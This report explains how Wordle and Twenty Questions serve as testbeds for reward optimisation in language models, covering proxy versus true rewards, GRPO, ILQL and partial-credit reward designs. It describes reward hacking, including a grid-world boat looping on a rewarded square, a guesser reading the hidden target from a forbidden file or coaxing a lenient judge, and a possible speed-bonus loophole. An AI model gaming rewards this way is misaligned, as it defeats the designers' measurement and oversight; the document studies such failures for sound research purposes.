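# Word-guessing games as test environments for reward optimisation in language models

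## How a guessing game becomes a reward experiment

In guessing games such as Wordle and Twenty Questions, one side holds a secret, usually a word or an object, and the other tries to identify it in a limited number of turns, using each reply to choose the next guess or question. Since 2022 researchers have trained language models, the programs behind chatbots, on such games. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games, a scoring rule gives each game a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring play more likely. The reward may differ from what the researcher wanted, but in a guessing game the researcher knows the secret and can measure the difference.

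In this report, the hidden target is the word or object that the player must find. The guesser is the language model that makes the guesses. The answerer is the person or system that replies to the guesser, and the judge is the person or system that decides whether a game counts as a success.

### The rules, and one turn of Wordle

The software engineer Josh Wardle released Wordle on the web in 2021 and sold it to The New York Times in January 2022. The player has six guesses to find a five-letter target word. After each guess, the program colours each letter green if it is in the right place, yellow if it is elsewhere in the word, and grey if it is not in the word. If a guess has more copies of a letter than the target has, the extra copies also turn grey. Bertsimas and Paskov write in *An Exact Solution to Wordle* that many players miss this rule. The original version, which they analyse,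 accepts 12,972 words as guesses, but only 2,315 of them can be the answer.

Take the target TOAST and the guess BOOST. B turns grey. The first O turns green, because TOAST has an O in second place. TOAST has no other O, so the second one turns grey. S and T turn green. (A player who read that grey O as "no O in the word" would strike out TOAST itself.)

Suppose that before this turn the player was considering twelve words: BOAST, BOOST, COAST, FROST, GHOST, HOIST, MOIST, ROAST, ROOST, TOAST, TWIST and WORST. The player keeps a word only if guessing BOOST would have produced exactly these colours with that word as the target. BOAST is ruled out because the B would have turned green, and ROOST because the second O would have turned green. FROST and GHOST are ruled out because their only O is the third letter, TWIST because it has no O, and BOOST because the game would have ended. That leaves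 COAST, HOIST, MOIST, ROAST, TOAST and WORST.

Twenty Questions is a parlour game from the eighteenth century or earlier. The answerer thinks of an object, and the guesser asks up to twenty yes-or-no questions and wins by naming it. Each answer can at best halve the list of possibilities, so twenty questions can distinguish at most 2^20 objects, a little over a million. A Wordle guess can produce up to 3^5 = 243 colourings, so six turns are plenty for 2,315 words, while yes-or-no questions could need twelve.

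For an experimenter, the bigger difference is how the replies are produced. A few lines of code can colour the letters of a guess, because this only requires comparing spellings. The answerer in Twenty Questions needs judgement to decide, for example, whether a wooden table counts as a vegetable or whether a laptop is bigger than a breadbox.

### A decision problem with a hidden state

Both games can be modelled as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a sequence of choices in which the player never sees part of the state. The unseen part is the target w, which stays fixed throughout the game. At turn t, the guesser has a history h_t of its earlier actions and the feedback on each. It takes an action a_t, which is a word or a question, and the answerer returns feedback f_t = F(a_t, w). Both are then added to the history. The guesser receives a reward at some point, often only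 when the game ends. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each possible next action given the history, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average.

Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and Bertsekas (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Wordle* that if all targets are equally likely at the start, the words that the feedback has not excluded stay equally likely. The list of remaining words therefore contains everything a player could know about the target from the history of guesses and feedback. A language model has no such list unless it writes one out. Its input is the transcript, and its policy is the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

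The list makes it possible to compute perfect play. Write V(S) for the number of further guesses that the best player needs on average when S is the list of surviving words. Then

V(S) = min over guesses a of [ 1 + Σ_c P(c) · V(S_c) ]

where c runs over the colourings that guess a might draw, P(c) is the chance of each, and S_c is the list that would survive it; a correct guess ends the game and adds nothing further. The six words above show what this equation captures. The best guess among the six themselves is ROAST. It may win at once, but it draws the same colours from COAST as from TOAST, and the same from HOIST as from MOIST, and the average from there comes to 2.17 guesses, counting ROAST. CHARM cannot be the answer. It does draw a different colouring from each of the six words, though, so the next guess always wins, and the average is exactly 2. Bertsimas and Paskov give a similar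 case. After LIGHT has turned up four green letters, a person who keeps changing the first letter can run out of turns, while the optimal player tries FERMS, which tests five first letters at once.

For the full game, the calculation took days on a 64-core computer. The best opening word is SALET. Bertsimas and Paskov find that optimal play from that opening averages 3.421 guesses and never needs the sixth. It finds 57.1 percent of the targets by the third guess, and only 3.3 percent require a fifth. Bhambri and colleagues credit Alex Selby with computing the optimum first. Methods that need far less computation come close. One is to choose, at each turn, the guess expected to reduce uncertainty about the target the most, known as the guess with the largest expected information gain. With the same opening word, this rule averages 3.61 guesses, 5.5 percent above the optimum. Bhambri and colleagues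 then take the ten guesses that the rule ranks highest, simulate the rest of the game for each, and choose the one that does best. Their average is 3.43, within 0.4 percent of the optimum.

So a model's Wordle score has a known ceiling, an average of 3.42 guesses, which shows how much room for improvement remains. A guesser that averages clearly fewer over the whole list, with lost games included, must be getting information from somewhere other than the coloured letters. The figure holds only for the original word list, when every target is equally likely and the player knows the list. A study with other words needs its own calculation, and a model that has never seen the list should do worse than one that has.

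A score below the ceiling, however, is not evidence of a faulty reward. Bertsimas and Paskov added random errors to the values V of positions three guesses into the game and recomputed the best play. Errors of up to 0.1 percent were enough to make the resulting strategy suboptimal, and errors of around 10 percent sometimes produced a player that could lose the game. Any player that learns these values approximately will probably score somewhat below the optimum. Twenty Questions has no comparable benchmark unless the experimenter fixes both the list of objects and the answer to every question.

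### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. The true reward measures what the experimenter wants and is calculated separately. For Wordle, the true reward might be the solve rate (the share of games in which the guesser finds the target in time) or a graded score that gives more points for a win in two turns than for a win in six. The proxy may be a different score, typically chosen because it is easier to learn from.

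When can raising the one lower the other? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal answer. Fix an environment and a set of policies. A pair of reward functions is *hackable* if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected true reward. Making such a change is reward hacking.

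Suppose, for example, that two guesses remain to find the answer among the six surviving words. The true reward is the solve rate, but the designer tries to reward progress with a scheme that gives one point for every green letter in those two guesses.

| Policy | Green letters per game (proxy) | Solve rate (true) |
|---|---|---|
| CHARM, then the one word that still fits | 5.67 | 100% |
| ROAST, then a word that still fits | 7.50 | 67% |

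A player who guesses CHARM leaves out the known letters O, S and T to learn something new, while one who guesses ROAST earns points for them again. A guesser that moves from the first row to the second gains almost two points a game but loses a third of its games.

Adding a bonus of more than 5.5 points for winning would put these two policies back in the right order. It would also correct some other pairs, but no bonus is large enough to correct them all. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Even with a bonus, the proxy ranks policies with the same solve rate by their green letters, so its ranking still differs from the true reward's.

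The argument is short for policies that can toss a coin before the game. Suppose the two rewards at least share a best policy and a worst one. Choosing between those two with a biased coin gives a mixture, and varying the bias gives a range of mixtures from worst to best. Under each reward, any other policy scores the same as one of these mixtures. If the matching mixture differs between the two rewards, any mixture between the two matches beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which is what hackable means.

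Skalse and colleagues show, however, that for a finite set of policies, some rewards differ from the true one in a non-trivial way and still cannot be hacked. Their example is a robot that decides which of three equally important rooms to clean. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two. A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the more pessimistic theorem looks like the relevant one, though its proof covers only finite environments and does not address which policies a given network can represent.

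The definition is strict because it counts even pairs of policies that no training run would ever visit. Its authors warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches the bad policy, and how soon. In the examples they cite, both rewards often rise together at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. An experimenter who checks the true reward only early in training would miss the collapse.

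### Three ways to train the guesser

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the usual training methods in a single scheme. Each method adjusts the probability of every token in a text, scaling the adjustment by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the text comes from and in the size and sign of the coefficient.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the text consists of examples that someone has selected, and the coefficient is 1 for every token. The model learns to imitate the examples, so a guesser trained on records of Wordle games learns to play like the people or programs in them, including their bad habits. The calculation does not use a reward.

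*Learning from preference pairs* uses two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. In a guessing game, a pair might be a win in three turns and a loss on the same target. The pairs can be used to train a separate reward model, which then scores new responses. Alternatively, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the guesser directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO has no explicit reward, but Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers have found over-optimisation in DPO similar to that with reward models.

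*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The current policy makes G attempts at the same task, for example G games with the same hidden target, and each attempt i earns a reward r_i. Its *advantage* is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and it clips each update to keep it small. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. The average of the group takes over that job in GRPO, which saves memory, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

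In the simplest form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the guesser wins after a wasteful second guess, that guess becomes more likely along with the others. *DeepSeekMath* also reports results for a version that rewards each step of the reasoning. It outperforms the simple version but requires a way to score each step.

The other ingredient is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference policy, usually the one that training started from. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as

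π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and the reference policy give to that token. The estimate is zero when the two agree. If training has lifted a token from 10 to 50 percent, the ratio is 0.2 and the estimate about 0.81, which *DeepSeekMath* multiplies by a coefficient of 0.04 before subtracting it from the objective. The penalty holds the model near its old behaviour in every direction alike. It slows a slide into reward hacking and slows real learning too. Some recipes do without it: *DAPO*, a widely used successor to GRPO, drops it, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) notes.

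### A group of four games

Suppose the guesser plays four games with the target TOAST and wins only the first. With a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The win has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each loss has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the moves of the winning game more likely and the moves of the losing games somewhat less likely.

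If all four games fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so no game differs from the average. The formula becomes 0/0, and in practice the training code sets all four advantages to zero. One game may have come within a letter of TOAST while another repeated the same wrong guess six times, but both get the same reward, so the update doesn't favour the better game. The advantages are also zero when all four games are won. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that the KL penalty, where there is one, still acts on such a group, so the model may drift back towards its reference policy without learning anything about Wordle.

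How often this happens depends on the guesser's chance p of winning. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G games has no differences as p^G + (1 − p)^G. With four games per group, that is 66 percent for a guesser that wins one game in ten and 96 percent for one that wins one in a hundred. With groups of 64, the number of attempts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the probabilities fall to about 0.1 percent and just over 50 percent. If the guesser never wins, groups of any size will have no differences.

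*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between model performance and the share of problems on which every attempt fails. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more often whatever made it worse.

*DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling and discards groups that are all right or all wrong, until the batch contains only groups with both wins and losses. This stops the discarded groups from diluting the update, but it doesn't help if the model never wins. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, recommends supervised fine-tuning first, and then partial credit for progress such as correct letters if the reward stays at zero. Four lost games can then earn different rewards, so the model can start to learn from them.

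The drawback is that the guesser now learns from a proxy, and GRPO can magnify small differences in that proxy. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, only the relative sizes of the differences within a group matter. Four lost games with rewards of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12 have the same advantages as three losses and one win: 1.73 for the last game and −0.58 for the others. When nothing else in the group varies, a 0.02 bonus that a designer may have meant as a gentle hint therefore affects the policy as strongly as a win would.

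### Programs, models and people

A guesser gets feedback from the reply to each move and from the game's score. A fixed program, a language model or a person can supply either one, and each of these sources makes different kinds of errors.

Wordle's colouring routine and a check that the last guess equals the target are both programs, so they return the same output for the same input and anyone can read their rules. Verma separates training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, from preference tuning, where a learned judge assigns the score. A program can still reward the wrong thing, as counting green letters does, but the experimenter can inspect the rule and work out on paper what is lost when a model exploits it.

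Language models provide the feedback when it requires understanding, as it does for most questions in Twenty Questions. Their errors are harder to list in advance. A model may answer yes to one wording of a question and no to another, and the guesser chooses the wording. Training can therefore favour wordings that get favourable responses from the answerer or the judge without improving play.

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and people disagree, but for many tasks their opinion is the only standard. Training rarely uses it directly. Usually, people compare some responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the guesser is trained on those predictions, so the reward contains the model's errors as well as the people's. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was rewarded for grasping an object when it had only placed itself between the object and the camera.

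One study can mix these sources, using a language model to answer the questions and a program to check the final guess. When the guesser in such a study misbehaves, the first step is to find out whether it was exploiting the language model or the program.

### What a known answer is good for

Open-ended chat has no known correct answer to check a response against. If people's ratings supply the training signal, the obvious way to check the result is to collect more ratings, from people with the same blind spots. In a guessing game, the experimenter knows the target word, so they can stop training at any step, have the model play a thousand new games, and count how many it solves. They can also give two versions of the model the same target, or add one flaw to the reward and keep everything else the same.

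Çağatan and Zhao argue that research on reward hacking has lacked environments like this. They write that most recent cases were discovered after the fact, in large commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. In response, they offer a set of small grid worlds rendered as text. In several of these, the reward that the model observes differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. In one, a boat is supposed to circle a track, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single rewarded square. Çağatan and Zhao then trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward, and the gap between the two rewards grew.

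Their study also shows how a hidden score can mislead. In a test of whether a model would resist being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached a near-perfect hidden score. Only the transcripts showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect and walked into it, which Çağatan and Zhao count as misunderstanding.

A solve rate has the same weakness, because it measures how often the guesser named the word but not how it did so. A guesser can be credited with solving every game by reading the target in a file it should not have opened, or by persuading a lenient judge to accept near misses. In those cases the solve rate is itself a proxy, and the experimenter needs a stricter true reward, such as the share of games won only by legitimate guesses.

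Word-guessing games also lack much of what makes chat hard to score. A chat user may want an answer that is accurate, kind and short, and two users may want different things, whereas a guess either matches the hidden word or doesn't. The games also end after a handful of turns, and a bad guess harms nobody, so an experiment on them cannot show how a model trades its score against someone's interests. Wordle's rules, word lists and popular opening words are all over the web, and were probably in the training data of any recent language model. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the objectives and rules of their grid worlds from the prompts, partly so that models would not recognise the tests. That precaution would hardly work with Wordle, because a model could recognise the game from its five-letter words and three colours.

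## Learning from recorded games: Wordle and Twenty Questions datasets

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a guesser learns from games that others have already played, without playing any during training. The training data are transcripts with a reward attached to each move, and the aim is to play better than the people or programs that produced them. Two works from the University of California, Berkeley, made word-guessing games standard tests of such methods for language models. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called ILQL and tested it on Wordle in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) then built *LMRL Gym*, a benchmark of eight tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and a game called Guess My City. Each task comes with recorded games and a simulator for testing the trained model.

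Both works give −1 for each wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so a Wordle win on the third guess scores −2 and a loss scores −6. Perfect play on the original word list would average −2.42. The reward is close to what most players want, but it makes a loss only one point worse than a win on the last guess. A guesser that wins 80 percent of its games on the third guess and loses the rest averages −2.8, which is better than the −3 averaged by one that wins every game on the fourth guess.

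### How ILQL learns values

ILQL works one token at a time. In its version of Wordle, each letter of a guess is a token, and the history h contains all the letters and colours so far.

1. One network learns to imitate the recorded players by supervised fine-tuning. Its probabilities are written π_β(a | h).
2. Another network estimates Q(h, a), the future reward to expect after choosing token a. For each recorded token, the training target is R + γV(h′), where R is the reward that followed, V(h′) is the estimated value of the next position, and γ = 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards.
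3. The same network estimates V(h) from the Q values of the tokens that players chose, using a lopsided error. With u = Q(h, a) − V(h), the error is τu² if u is positive and (1 − τ)u² if it is negative. At τ = 0.5, V settles at the average of those Q values. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest of them.
4. During play, the guesser chooses tokens with probability π(a | h) ∝ π_β(a | h) · exp(β(Q(h, a) − V(h))). Tokens that look better than the position's value become more likely, and β sets how strongly.

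Each Q depends on the V of the next position, and each V depends on the Qs at its own position, so repeated passes spread the value of a good finish back to the moves that made it possible.

Suppose ten recorded players reached the same position. One made a move worth −1 and nine made a move worth −4. The average value is −3.7, but with τ = 0.9 the lopsided error puts V at −2.5. If each move were a single token, an imitator would choose the better move 10 percent of the time. Step 4 raises that share to 69 percent with β = 1, and to more than 99.9 percent with β = 4, the lowest setting Snell and colleagues tried on Wordle.

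The learned Q is itself a proxy, and it is least reliable for moves that don't appear in the data. A guesser that chose the move with the highest Q would tend to pick moves whose value the network had overestimated. ILQL has several defences against this. V is based only on recorded moves, an extra training term lowers the Q of unrecorded tokens, and step 4 still multiplies by the imitator's probability. Training also uses the lower of two Q estimates.

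### When the recorded players differ in skill

Training an imitator only on the best games gives it fewer poor moves to copy, but this discards good moves from lost games and keeps poor moves from lucky wins. ILQL can join a good opening from one game to a good finish from another, even if no recorded player managed both. Researchers call this *stitching*. ILQL is also less affected by luck, because Q averages over the different replies that followed a move.

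Snell and colleagues built a synthetic Wordle dataset to test this. A strong program, which always guesses the word with the largest expected information gain, supplied 9 percent of the games. A deliberately bad program, which plays the strong program's first two words and then keeps repeating them, supplied 45.5 percent. The remaining 45.5 percent came from a mediocre program that guesses at random half the time and otherwise picks a word that fits the known letters.

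Five out of six games that start with the strong opening therefore end badly. A method that judges an opening by how games usually continued will prefer the mediocre program's opening. In the example of the ten players, the average value of their position is −3.7, so a method that used the average would choose an alternative worth −3 instead. ILQL values the position at −2.5 and would choose it over that alternative.

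Snell and colleagues compared full ILQL with a version that sets τ = 0.5, which they call single-step RL because it improves on the recorded players' average only once. Full ILQL gave the better move the higher value more often than single-step RL did. The test compared learned values on data designed to separate the two methods, so it confirms the mechanism but cannot show how much stitching matters in ordinary data.

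### The games from Twitter

For a more natural test, Snell and colleagues used 214,930 Wordle games that people had posted on Twitter. These posts show the colours of each guess but not the words, so the researchers filled in words that would produce the same colours, drawing them from a random set of 200. Several sequences of words usually fit, so one post can yield several training games.

Only the colour patterns and the number of turns come from people, so a guesser trained on the data cannot learn which words people like to open with. Snell and colleagues argue that the games still represent average human performance, because filling in the words leaves the number of turns unchanged. That holds at best for people who post their results, and players who lose have less reason to post.

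| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all games | −2.61 |
| Imitation of the best games | −2.38 |
| Single-step RL | −2.23 |
| ILQL | −2.13 |
| Information-gain program, for comparison | −1.75 |

ILQL's −2.13 is better than perfect play on the full list, which is possible because there are only 200 words to distinguish. The networks had the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, but started from random weights, so prior knowledge of Wordle cannot explain the result.

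Plain imitation trails the information-gain program by 0.86 points. Single-step RL makes up 0.38 of that and ILQL 0.48, so most of ILQL's gain came from using values at all. ILQL's lead of 0.10 over single-step RL exceeds the reported error of 0.03 on each score, but some of it may be due to tuning, since Snell and colleagues tried twelve combinations of τ and β for ILQL and three settings for single-step RL, and reported the best of each.

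They also used ILQL in a game about a hidden image, where changing the reward exposed a gap between what it penalised and what it was meant to discourage. The guesser asks questions about the image and loses a point each turn until a separate model can identify the image well enough from the dialogue. To discourage yes-or-no questions, one version of the reward subtracted two points whenever the reply was exactly "yes" or "no". A broader version also penalised replies containing words such as "maybe" or "appears".

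A guesser trained with the exact-match penalty averaged −5.57 on the exact-match reward but −8.24 on the broader one. A guesser trained with the broader penalty averaged −6.57 on the broader reward and did no worse on the exact-match one. The exact-match penalty did not penalise questions that draw replies like "it appears so". This was not reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense, however, because training with the exact-match penalty still greatly improved the broader reward, which averaged −14.97 for a guesser trained with neither penalty.

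### The guessing games in LMRL Gym

A program generated all of LMRL Gym's Wordle data, a million games using a list of 400 words. It guessed at random about two thirds of the time and otherwise chose a word that fitted the known letters.

Its Twenty Questions data are also synthetic. Abdulhai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play both sides of 1,000 games, then trained smaller models on those transcripts to generate 100,000 more. Their paper identifies the smaller model as GPT2-medium in one place and FLAN-T5-XL in another. The hidden object is one of 158. The guesser loses a point for each question that does not name it, so scores run from 0, for naming it on the first question, to −20, for never naming it. The recorded guessers succeeded in 31 percent of games and averaged −17.3.

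In Twenty Questions, a language model answers the questions, but a separate program checks whether the guesser has won. The program accepts a question as a correct guess if its only nouns are the target's name and they come at the end, so "Is it bigger than a football?" would win if the target were a football. The guesser can gain little by exploiting this flaw because it still has to name the target.

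Guess My City uses the same scoring and has 100 cities and 100,000 generated dialogues. It allows open-ended questions, such as one about a favourite local dish.

| Method | Wordle | Twenty Questions | Guess My City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the recorded games | −4.12 | −17.3 | −18.8 |
| Imitation | −2.81 | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| Imitation of the best games | −2.85 | −14.6 | −15.2 |
| Monte Carlo returns | −2.16 | −13.9 | −11.2 |
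| ILQL | −2.04 | −14.2 | −12.5 |
| PPO, with new games during training | −2.63 | −14.9 | −15.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted with examples | −5.42 | −13.0 | −10.1 |

ILQL did best on Wordle, scoring close to the −1.94 of a strong scripted player. On the two dialogue games, it scored lower than Monte Carlo returns, a simpler method that fits Q directly to the reward that followed in each recorded game. Stitching should give ILQL the advantage, but Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that its way of learning values is harder to scale to complex text. The gap is only 0.3 points in Twenty Questions, with no margin of error given, and more than a point in Guess My City.

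GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, beat every trained guesser on the dialogue games but was far behind on Wordle. Abdulhai and colleagues think it did well on the dialogue games because a related model, GPT-3.5, had produced the data used to build the simulated answerers. GPT-4's larger size probably helped too, since the trained guessers were versions of GPT-2 and had much less general knowledge about objects and cities.

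None of these Twenty Questions scores is close to ideal play. A guesser that knew the 158 objects would average about −6.8 if every question split the remaining objects in half and every answer were correct. Real questions rarely split a list so evenly, but the benchmark's normalised scale may still understate the room for improvement. GPT-4 gets 95.7 out of 100 on that scale, where 100 corresponds to −12.6.

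### Human play without human ratings

The Twitter data record how people played, but nobody rated the guesses. For LMRL Gym, sixteen people rated dialogues from 1 to 5 for how natural they sounded, and gave similar ratings to dialogues from GPT and from a trained model. Abdulhai and colleagues used these ratings to check the simulators and did not train on them.

We know of no study that trains a reward model on people's ratings of guesses or questions, though one may exist. The closest is probably *Playing 20 Question Game with Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Its guesser was a small neural network that chose from 500 fixed questions to identify one of 1,000 famous people. Thousands of users had answered the questions, and a simulator replied to the guesser with their most common answer for each famous person.

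A game earned +30 for a win and −30 for a loss, so the reward didn't show which questions had helped. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to assign each question a reward between 0 and 1, using the game's later reward, mapped into the same range, as the training target. Because the outcome is ±30, that target is almost exactly 1 after a win and 0 after a loss, so the network in effect learns to estimate the chance of winning. This learned reward is based partly on human answers, but no person judged whether a question was good. The question rewards are too small for a lost game to outscore a won one, although a policy could still accept a slightly lower win rate to earn more of them.

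Performance in Wordle can be measured by counting turns, but for Reddit comments Snell and colleagues used a reward model trained on human judgments. It learned to predict whether readers would upvote a comment, and ILQL then used its predictions to train a second model to write comments. The second model got a perfect 10 from the reward model. Its comments also averaged −5 on a toxicity scale where −5 means moderately toxic, worse than the −3.51 of a model trained only to imitate comments. It is unknown whether readers would have upvoted these comments. The researchers found that human raters could not judge this reliably, and treated the reward model's score as the closest available measure of the true reward.

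### Later work on the same games

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, gave two reasons why methods like ILQL scale poorly to large language models. First, the target for Q keeps moving as V changes, which makes training unstable. Second, the part of the network that outputs values starts from random weights, so it cannot use the word probabilities that the model learned in pretraining. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had addressed the instability by treating value learning as classification, and used the ILQL Wordle data to compare this with the usual squared error.

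*Q-SFT* stores the values in the token probabilities. It weights the imitation loss for each recorded token by that token's estimated value and spreads the remaining weight over the other tokens. On Twenty Questions, it scored −13.1 against ILQL's −14.2. On Wordle, it scored −2.11 against ILQL's −2.08. This fits the explanation that Q-SFT gains by preserving pretraining, because both Wordle models started from random weights. Q-SFT also beat ILQL by a large margin on Twenty Questions when Hong and colleagues used larger versions of GPT-2 and a tenth of the data.

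Their Wordle imitator scored −3.81, a full point below the one in LMRL Gym, although the recorded games averaged −4.12 in both papers. The way the imitator picks its words may explain the gap. Always taking the most probable word filters out many of the recorded players' random guesses, while sampling reproduces them. The reported advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation therefore depends a good deal on how well the imitator is set up.

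Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2025) presented a version of the benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. Later that year, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, replaced the numerical value with a written critique. The model predicts how the game will continue, explains what is wrong with its next question, and learns to ask a revised version. In one example, the target is a raisin and the guesser asks about one colour after another. According to the critique, asking about taste or size would narrow down the possibilities faster.

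This method trains the guesser with GPT-5 as a live answerer and tests it on 500 objects not used in training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 26.0 percent of games, compared with 18.4 percent after GRPO training. A 32-billion-parameter model won 32.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent after GRPO training. GPT-5, prompted to play as guesser, won 30.2 percent. These rates cannot be compared with LMRL Gym's scores, because the objects and the answerer are different and the reward counts only wins, regardless of how many questions they take.

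## Partial credit in Wordle training

A model trained on recorded games can learn from other players' wins, but one trained with GRPO on its own games has to win some of them itself, and small models seldom do. Charbel reports in *I Taught a 4B Parameter LLM to Play Wordle* that Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 won 4.7 percent of 150 games before training. At that rate, 82 percent of groups of four games contain no win, and the model would learn nothing from those groups if only wins were rewarded.

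Partial credit gives lost games different scores. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that language models can learn behaviour they almost never show at first if the reward measures how close each attempt came. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), a paper on training models to write code for graphics processors, estimates that giving credit for code that merely compiles raises the usable training signal from near zero to about 44 percent.

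Another remedy changes the advantage instead of the reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for every success and −1 for every failure, so that the model still updates when every game in a group is lost. But the update penalises the moves in all lost games equally, so a near miss still gets no more credit than a hopeless game.

### A reward with four parts

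Verifiers, a code library from the company Prime Intellect, includes a Wordle environment whose reward is a weighted sum of four scores.

| Component | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 1 |
| Speed bonus | 1/n for a win on guess n, 0 for a loss | 1 |
| Partial credit | After a loss, 0.2 per green and 0.1 per yellow letter in the latest guess; 0 after a win | 1 |
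| Format | Up to 1 for following the required layout | 0.2 |

A well-formatted win on guess n therefore earns 1.2 + 1/n. The documentation gives a total of 2.53 for a win on the third guess, but the weights add up to 1.53. A shortened version elsewhere in the Verifiers documentation keeps only the correct answer and the speed bonus.

The table gives the rewards for three well-formatted games with the target TOAST. The quick win is BOOST, TOAST. The slow win is BOOST, HOIST, MOIST, BOAST, ROAST, TOAST, played by someone who ignores grey letters. The near miss is the same as the slow win, but with COAST as the last guess. The rewards are calculated under the published rule and under two variants that count the letter credit of every wrong guess. One variant sums this credit, and the other divides the sum by the number of guesses in the game.

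| Game | Published rule | Letter credit summed | Letter credit averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick win | 1.70 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Slow win | 1.37 | 4.77 | 1.93 |
| Near miss | 1.00 | 4.40 | 0.90 |

The published rewards rank these three games in the order a designer would want, and they score any win above any loss. A loss can earn at most 0.8 in letter credit, for four greens or for three greens and two yellows, so the best loss scores 1.00, while the slowest win scores 1.37.

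Summing the credit across turns reverses much of this ranking. The near miss now earns almost twice as much as the quick win, because the model receives credit for O, S and T again on every turn of a long game. Averaging restores the order but reduces the reward for speed, as the gap between the two wins shrinks from 0.33 to 0.07.

The published rule also passes the earlier test that plain green-letter counting failed, in which six words remained and the player had two guesses. If those are the fifth and sixth guesses, guessing CHARM first and then winning earns 1.37 every time. Guessing ROAST first earns 1.25 on average, because a third of those games are lost.

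Ranking the games correctly is not quite enough under GRPO, because the distances between scores also affect the advantages. Suppose a group contains one win on the sixth guess and three losses, with rewards of 1.37, 1.00, 0.40 and 0.30. The advantages are 1.37, 0.53, −0.84 and −1.07, so training makes the moves in the loss that scored 1.00 more likely. With a win-only reward, that game's advantage would be −0.58. Reinforcing near misses is useful early in training, when coming close is progress, but less so once the model can win.

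The speed bonus may have a loophole too. The code counts a message as a guess only if the opening tag, the word and the closing tag are on one line. If the game also accepts a guess spread over several lines, a guesser could write its wrong guesses that way and get the full bonus of 1 for a win on the sixth turn.

### A reward with one part

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Wordle with GRPO using TRL* is a tutorial for training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. In its current version, the entire reward is the score the game environment returned after the last guess, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The code overwrites the stored reward at every guess, so rewards don't accumulate over turns, and it sets the reward to 0 after an invalid move. The quick win, the slow win and the near miss above would score 1, 1 and 0.

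The environment also reports green and yellow letter matches, according to Hugging Face's *TextArena Environment*, but the tutorial does not use them. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains that win-only rewards gave "cleaner training signals" than partial credit in the company's experiments with Wordle and Sudoku.

The guide publishes no figures for that comparison, so its reliability is hard to judge. Group size may be part of the explanation. The tutorial plays only two games per group, so under partial credit one extra yellow letter could produce the same advantages, +1 and −1, as a win and a loss. *AMDKernelVault* omits the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward produce small advantages.

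With a win-only reward, a model with Gemma's 4.7 percent win rate would learn nothing from 91 percent of such pairs. Hugging Face found that Qwen3-1.7B repeated itself less and guessed correctly more often after training, but could not win consistently with its reasoning mode switched off, whereas OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-20b could. *Playpen* (2025), an environment for training models in dialogue games, also uses a 0/1 reward for Wordle, but in the word game Taboo it gives 1/n for success in n turns.

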